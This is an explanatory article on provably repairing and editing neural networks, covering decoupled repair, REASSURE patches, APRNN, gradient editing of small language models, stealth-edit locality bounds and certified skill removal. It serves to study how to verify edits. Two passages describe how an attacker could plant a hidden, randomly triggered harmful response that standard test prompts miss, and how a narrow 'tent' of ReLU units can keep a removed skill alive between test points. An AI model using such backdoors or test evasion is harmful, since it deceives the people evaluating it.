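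Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two roles by keeping two copies of the weights. The activation copy never changes, and it determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output. At first the copies are identical, so the network behaves as before. If the developer then changes one layer of the value copy by Δ, the output on any fixed input x changes linearly:

N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ,

where J_x is the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's value weights. The specification gives linear inequalities C_x N′(x) ≤ d_x for each listed input, and the task becomes

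minimise ‖Δ‖, subject to C_x ( N(x) + J_x Δ ) ≤ d_x for every listed x.

The size ‖Δ‖ is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. A linear-programming solver either finds the smallest Δ or proves that no change to that layer of the value copy can satisfy the list.

The top-answer test fits this form because it only requires *Port* to score at least as high as every other token. The 20% threshold that Hewitt and colleagues set for capitals doesn't fit it, because a probability depends on the exponentials of all the scores.

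### A worked example

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a network that has one input. For positive x, it computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose it should be between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let a be the change to the weight on x in the first unit, b the change to the weight on x in the second, and c the change to the second unit's constant. The new outputs are

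- at x = 0.5, where only the first unit is on: −0.5 − 0.5a
- at x = 1.5, where both are on: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first requirement means that a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second means that 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7, and the smallest change that achieves this is b = 1.13 and c = 0. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2, and the absolute changes add up to 1.73.

The same changes would fail in an ordinary network. The second unit would compute ReLU(2.13x − 1), which switches on at x = 0.47 instead of 1. At x = 0.5 it would add 0.07, making the output −0.73, which is outside the required range. The activation copy prevents this by keeping the unit off until x = 1.

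The separation, however, makes the output discontinuous. At x = 1 the second unit now switches on with a contribution of 1.13 rather than zero, so the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. The repair also changes the output at unlisted points. At x = 0.9, for example, it falls from −0.9 to −1.44. The method guarantees the smallest change to the weights, which is not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour.

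The side effects were moderate when Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 difficult photographs, of which it had classified only 18.6% correctly. They tried editing ten layers, one at a time. The solver found a repair for seven, proved that none existed for two, and ran out of time on one. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning until all 752 photographs were classified correctly lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4, depending on the settings.

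### From points to regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same units are on, so the output is a linear function of the input. Changing the value copy doesn't move these regions. Because the function is linear, its outputs over a flat-sided region all stay within the required range exactly when its outputs at the corners do. A requirement on infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to a requirement on a finite list of corners.

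In the example, suppose the output should be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the solver has to check x = 1 from both sides because the output may jump there. The corner at 0.5 requires a to be at least −0.2, and the corner at 1, approached from the left, requires a to be at most −0.2. So a must be exactly −0.2, and no other change is needed. The outputs at the corners are then −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

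Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a digit classifier that failed on foggy images. For 100 digits, they required the classifier to give the right answer at every point on the line between the clear image and the foggy one. The guarantee covered only these 100 lines, but one repair also raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy images from 19.5% to 62.4%. It lowered accuracy on clear images by 2.4 points.

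They also repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. Outside the slices, the repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 known failures and broke none of 5,466 correct outputs. But finding all the linear regions was practical only in one or two dimensions, so they couldn't prove the full safety property.

### A patch that is active in one region

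Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that decoupled networks can be discontinuous and that even a small weight change can affect outputs everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network to it.

They give the example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

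The output should stay between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). All the failures are in the linear region A where both units are on and f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The first step is to find a linear function p such that f + p stays in range throughout A. The patch printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, doesn't work because it makes the output −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4). Using p = (1 − 3x₁ − x₂)/3 works because it reduces the output in A by a third, so the maximum becomes 2.

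The second step is to confine p to A. REASSURE builds a support function s from ReLU units, which is 1 on A and falls to zero just outside. The patch is

h = ReLU(p + Ks − K) − ReLU(−p + Ks − K),

where K is at least as large as |p| can be anywhere. Inside A, s is 1 and h equals p. Where s is zero, both terms are zero and the patch does nothing. A parameter γ controls how fast s falls: it reaches zero once any inequality that defines A fails by at least 1/γ.

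With γ = 10 and K = 1, the output at (0.95, 0), just outside A, changes from 1.9 to 1.78. At (0.9, 0), it stays exactly 1.8.

Fu and Li prove that, for a large enough γ, a patch has limited side effects:

- On any linear region that doesn't touch A, the output is exactly the same as before.
- Any neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meets it.

Outputs in the neighbouring regions can still change, as at (0.95, 0), but not enough to violate the specification. Fu and Li also prove that a new patch doesn't break an earlier one. No other ReLU network that is linear on A and meets the specification there has a smaller maximum change from the original output than the patched network.

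A simplified collision-avoidance network had an accuracy of 97.9% before repair. After repairs to 50 faulty regions, its accuracy was 98.1% with REASSURE and 83.8% with a decoupled network. In a related test, the decoupled network broke 8% of the correct regions, while REASSURE broke none.

This is the strongest guarantee about behaviour elsewhere, but it would be hard to use on a language model. Standard Transformers aren't piecewise linear, because they contain operations such as softmax. Even in a ReLU network, a paraphrase of the edited prompt could easily fall in a different linear region, so a patch might correct little beyond the exact prompt. High-dimensional inputs also require a great many inequalities. For AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li therefore applied the patch to the network's internal features. The locality guarantee then applies only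 to features, and images that look quite different may have similar features.

### Provable editing of language models

A later method, APRNN, keeps the network in its ordinary form. It requires each unit to stay on or off, as it was before the edit, at every listed input. In the one-input example, this rules out the first repair, which would switch on the second unit at x = 0.5. The smallest remaining repair is a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The changes add up to 1.9 instead of 1.73, but the network needs no second copy of the weights and has no jumps. The drawback is that the method may find no repair even when one that switches some units exists.

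*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) again covers whole regions of inputs. Its method, PREPARED, takes a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, both with flat sides. It computes bounds on the network's output as a function of the new parameters, then uses a linear program to choose parameters that keep those bounds inside the acceptable set. Tao and Thakur used it to make classifiers, including versions of BERT that classify sentiment in text, robust to small changes in the input.

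*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applied APRNN's idea to the gradients of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models with one to two billion parameters. Gradients can indicate how much each word contributed to a model's answer. Tao and Thakur took 200 sentences whose sentiment the model had misjudged and required these contributions to be close to those in a larger model. Their edit met every constraint, whereas fine-tuning met at most 67%. The edit took 10 minutes for Llama, whose accuracy on other sentences fell by 0.9 percentage points, and 32 minutes for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

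So hard constraints are feasible on language models of this size, partly because the linear program can be limited to the last few layers. But the guarantee covers only the listed sentences, and the developer still has to test the edited model on all other sentences.

### How often can an edit fire by accident?

If a developer can't prove that an edit never affects unrelated inputs, a bound on how often it does may be enough. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) derive such a bound in *Stealth edits to large language models* for edits that depend on a detector. The detector is a single unit that triggers a correction. It fires when the model's internal vector for a prompt, scaled to length one, is close to the vector for the edited prompt. If the developer puts the detectors in an added block of ReLU units and none of them fires, the model's output is exactly the same as before the edit.

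The bound depends on how spread out the vectors of ordinary prompts are. Let q be the probability that two randomly chosen prompts have vectors too close together to separate, at a level set by the detector's threshold. Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as

n = −1 − log₂ q,

and prove that

probability that a random prompt triggers the edit ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2).

Substituting the definition shows that the right-hand side is √q. The bound holds because two vectors close to the same edited prompt must also be fairly close to each other. If a share r of prompts trigger the edit, then two random prompts both trigger it with probability r², which can't exceed q, so r is at most √q. For example, if n is 19, at most one unrelated prompt in 1,024 triggers the edit.

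ROME and MEMIT have no comparable bound. Their updates are linear and have no detector, so each edit alters the internal vectors of practically every input. GRACE fits the theory, because its test of distance from a stored key is equivalent to such a detector when vectors have length one. This would explain why GRACE had perfect locality but almost no generality in the UniEdit comparison. Sutton and colleagues likewise intend each edit to change the output for only one prompt.

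The bound also weakens as edits accumulate. With 1,000 edits that can each fire on up to one prompt in 1,024, the combined bound is 98%, though the true rate may be far lower. The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the distribution used to calculate q. Prompts close to the edit, such as hard negatives, may trigger it much more often.

An attacker could use the same mechanism to plant a harmful response. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the attacker chooses the trigger at random from a sufficiently varied set, any fixed test prompt is very unlikely to set off the response. A standard set of test prompts would therefore probably miss it.

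### Certifying that a skill is gone

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, published in October, prove what an edit does over a whole region. They study edits that should remove one skill, A, and preserve another, B. Their networks have an output for each skill, which is positive when the skill is active. If g is the edited network, the definitions are:

- Removal: g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region where the original network's output for A was positive.
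- Preservation: g_B(x) > 0 throughout the region where B should be active, and g_B(x) ≤ 0 throughout the region where it shouldn't.
- Certified radius: the largest distance by which a region can grow in every direction with the claim still true.

An SMT solver can check whether a claim about a ReLU network holds for every input in a region. It searches for an input that violates the claim, and either returns one or proves that none exists.

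Uddin and colleagues compare their work with BlockCert, a method that bounds the change in a model's outputs on a finite set of prompts. Such a bound doesn't guarantee that an edit removes a skill and leaves others intact, because outputs can change a lot without the skill disappearing, and a small change can still damage another skill.

### Why passing every test isn't a proof

Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal over a continuous region. A black-box test uses only the model's outputs, and a deterministic one doesn't choose its inputs at random.

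The proof constructs an edit that defeats any given test. Finitely many test points always leave a gap between two neighbouring values of the first input coordinate, x₀. Three ReLU units can form a narrow peak inside this gap:

tent(x₀) = β [ ReLU(x₀ − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x₀ − c) + ReLU(x₀ − c − w) ].

The function tent(x₀) is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, and returns to zero at c + w. An edit disables the main units for skill A but leaves the three units that produce tent(x₀), so the output for A becomes tent(x₀) − βw/2. This output is negative at every test point but positive in a band of width w around c, where the skill survives.

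Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic tester approves a model that has lost the skill. Someone could record the tester's queries and add a peak to the model that avoids all of them. The new model has the skill but gives the same answers, so the tester approves it too. A deterministic tester can therefore avoid wrong approvals only by never approving a successful edit.

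Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network and tested an edit meant to remove skill A on a grid of 40,401 points. The skill appeared to be gone at all of them, and a solver proved that skill B was intact. But the solver also found an input where skill A was still active, in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points 0.002 apart.

The theorem requires a continuous region, but the set of prompts of up to ten tokens is finite. A developer could in principle test them all, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷, too many to test in practice.

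Similar cases can also arise without sabotage. Uddin and colleagues found three among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs. In each case, the edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but the solver found an input where the skill survived. They found no such cases among another 160 networks with two or three inputs.

### What random tests can establish

The theorem does not cover random testing, which can find failures that a grid misses. The grid of 40,401 points contains only 201 distinct values of x₀, all outside the band. The band takes up 0.15% of the region, so about 2,000 random points would have a 95% chance of hitting it. Uddin and colleagues also tried 300 random points, which had a 64% chance of missing it.

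If m random inputs all pass, a developer can be 95% confident that the edit fails on at most about 3/m of inputs. For the three trained networks, Uddin and colleagues tested two million random points without finding the surviving skill, so the same rule limits it to at most 0.00015% of the input space. A set of 1,000 random tests would miss a failure that rare at least 99.8% of the time.

A low estimated failure rate may be enough for a factual correction, where one wrong answer in a million does little harm. It is much weaker evidence that a dangerous skill is gone, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The estimate also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. As with a limit on average loss, a low overall failure rate can hide a high rate on an unusual kind of prompt.

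### How far the proofs reach

Exact solvers can handle only very small networks. Transformers normally use softmax and layer normalisation, which the exact method can't represent, so Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation for these models. It computes upper and lower limits on the output layer by layer. Any claim it certifies is true, but it may fail to certify some true claims. The table shows some of the certified radii.

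| Network | Method | Input dimensions | Removal of A | Preservation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input ReLU network | Exact | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 numbers per token | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 64 numbers per token | Bounds | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

For the standard transformer, a search first found a counterexample to the removal claim at a distance of 0.03, so the true radius is between 0.0091 and 0.03.

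A preserved skill can become more fragile. In the simplified transformer, the certified radius for skill B fell from 0.0344 to 0.0125 after the edit. Some of a removed skill's behaviour can also remain. In one ReLU network, the output for A stayed below zero throughout the region, as removal requires, but it still varied with the input that used to activate it. The largest variation fell only from 63 to 10.

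Whether an effect can be guaranteed also depends on the type of edit. For networks with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues prove that disabling units has no effect on skill B if those units don't feed into B's output. They contrast this with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. In the two-input network, strong steering reduced the radius for B from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In the simplified transformer, no strength of steering both removed A and preserved B.

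These results are far from a guarantee for a chatbot. The standard transformer has only two layers, and the exact method ran out of time on a simplified transformer with 12 numbers per token once the region included noise. The proofs for transformers allow small amounts of noise in the embeddings. But replacing one token with another moves an embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for the standard transformer, so a guarantee for the noise around one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with one word changed. The proof for the simplified transformer covers every possible sequence of tokens, but the sequences are only six tokens long.

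Certification also requires a rule for deciding whether a skill is present. Uddin and colleagues chose skills for which such a rule exists, such as adding numbers modulo 5 or detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. No such rule exists for deciding whether an answer gives dangerous help, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about it. For a factual edit, the right answer to one prompt is easy to specify, but the edit scope often isn't.
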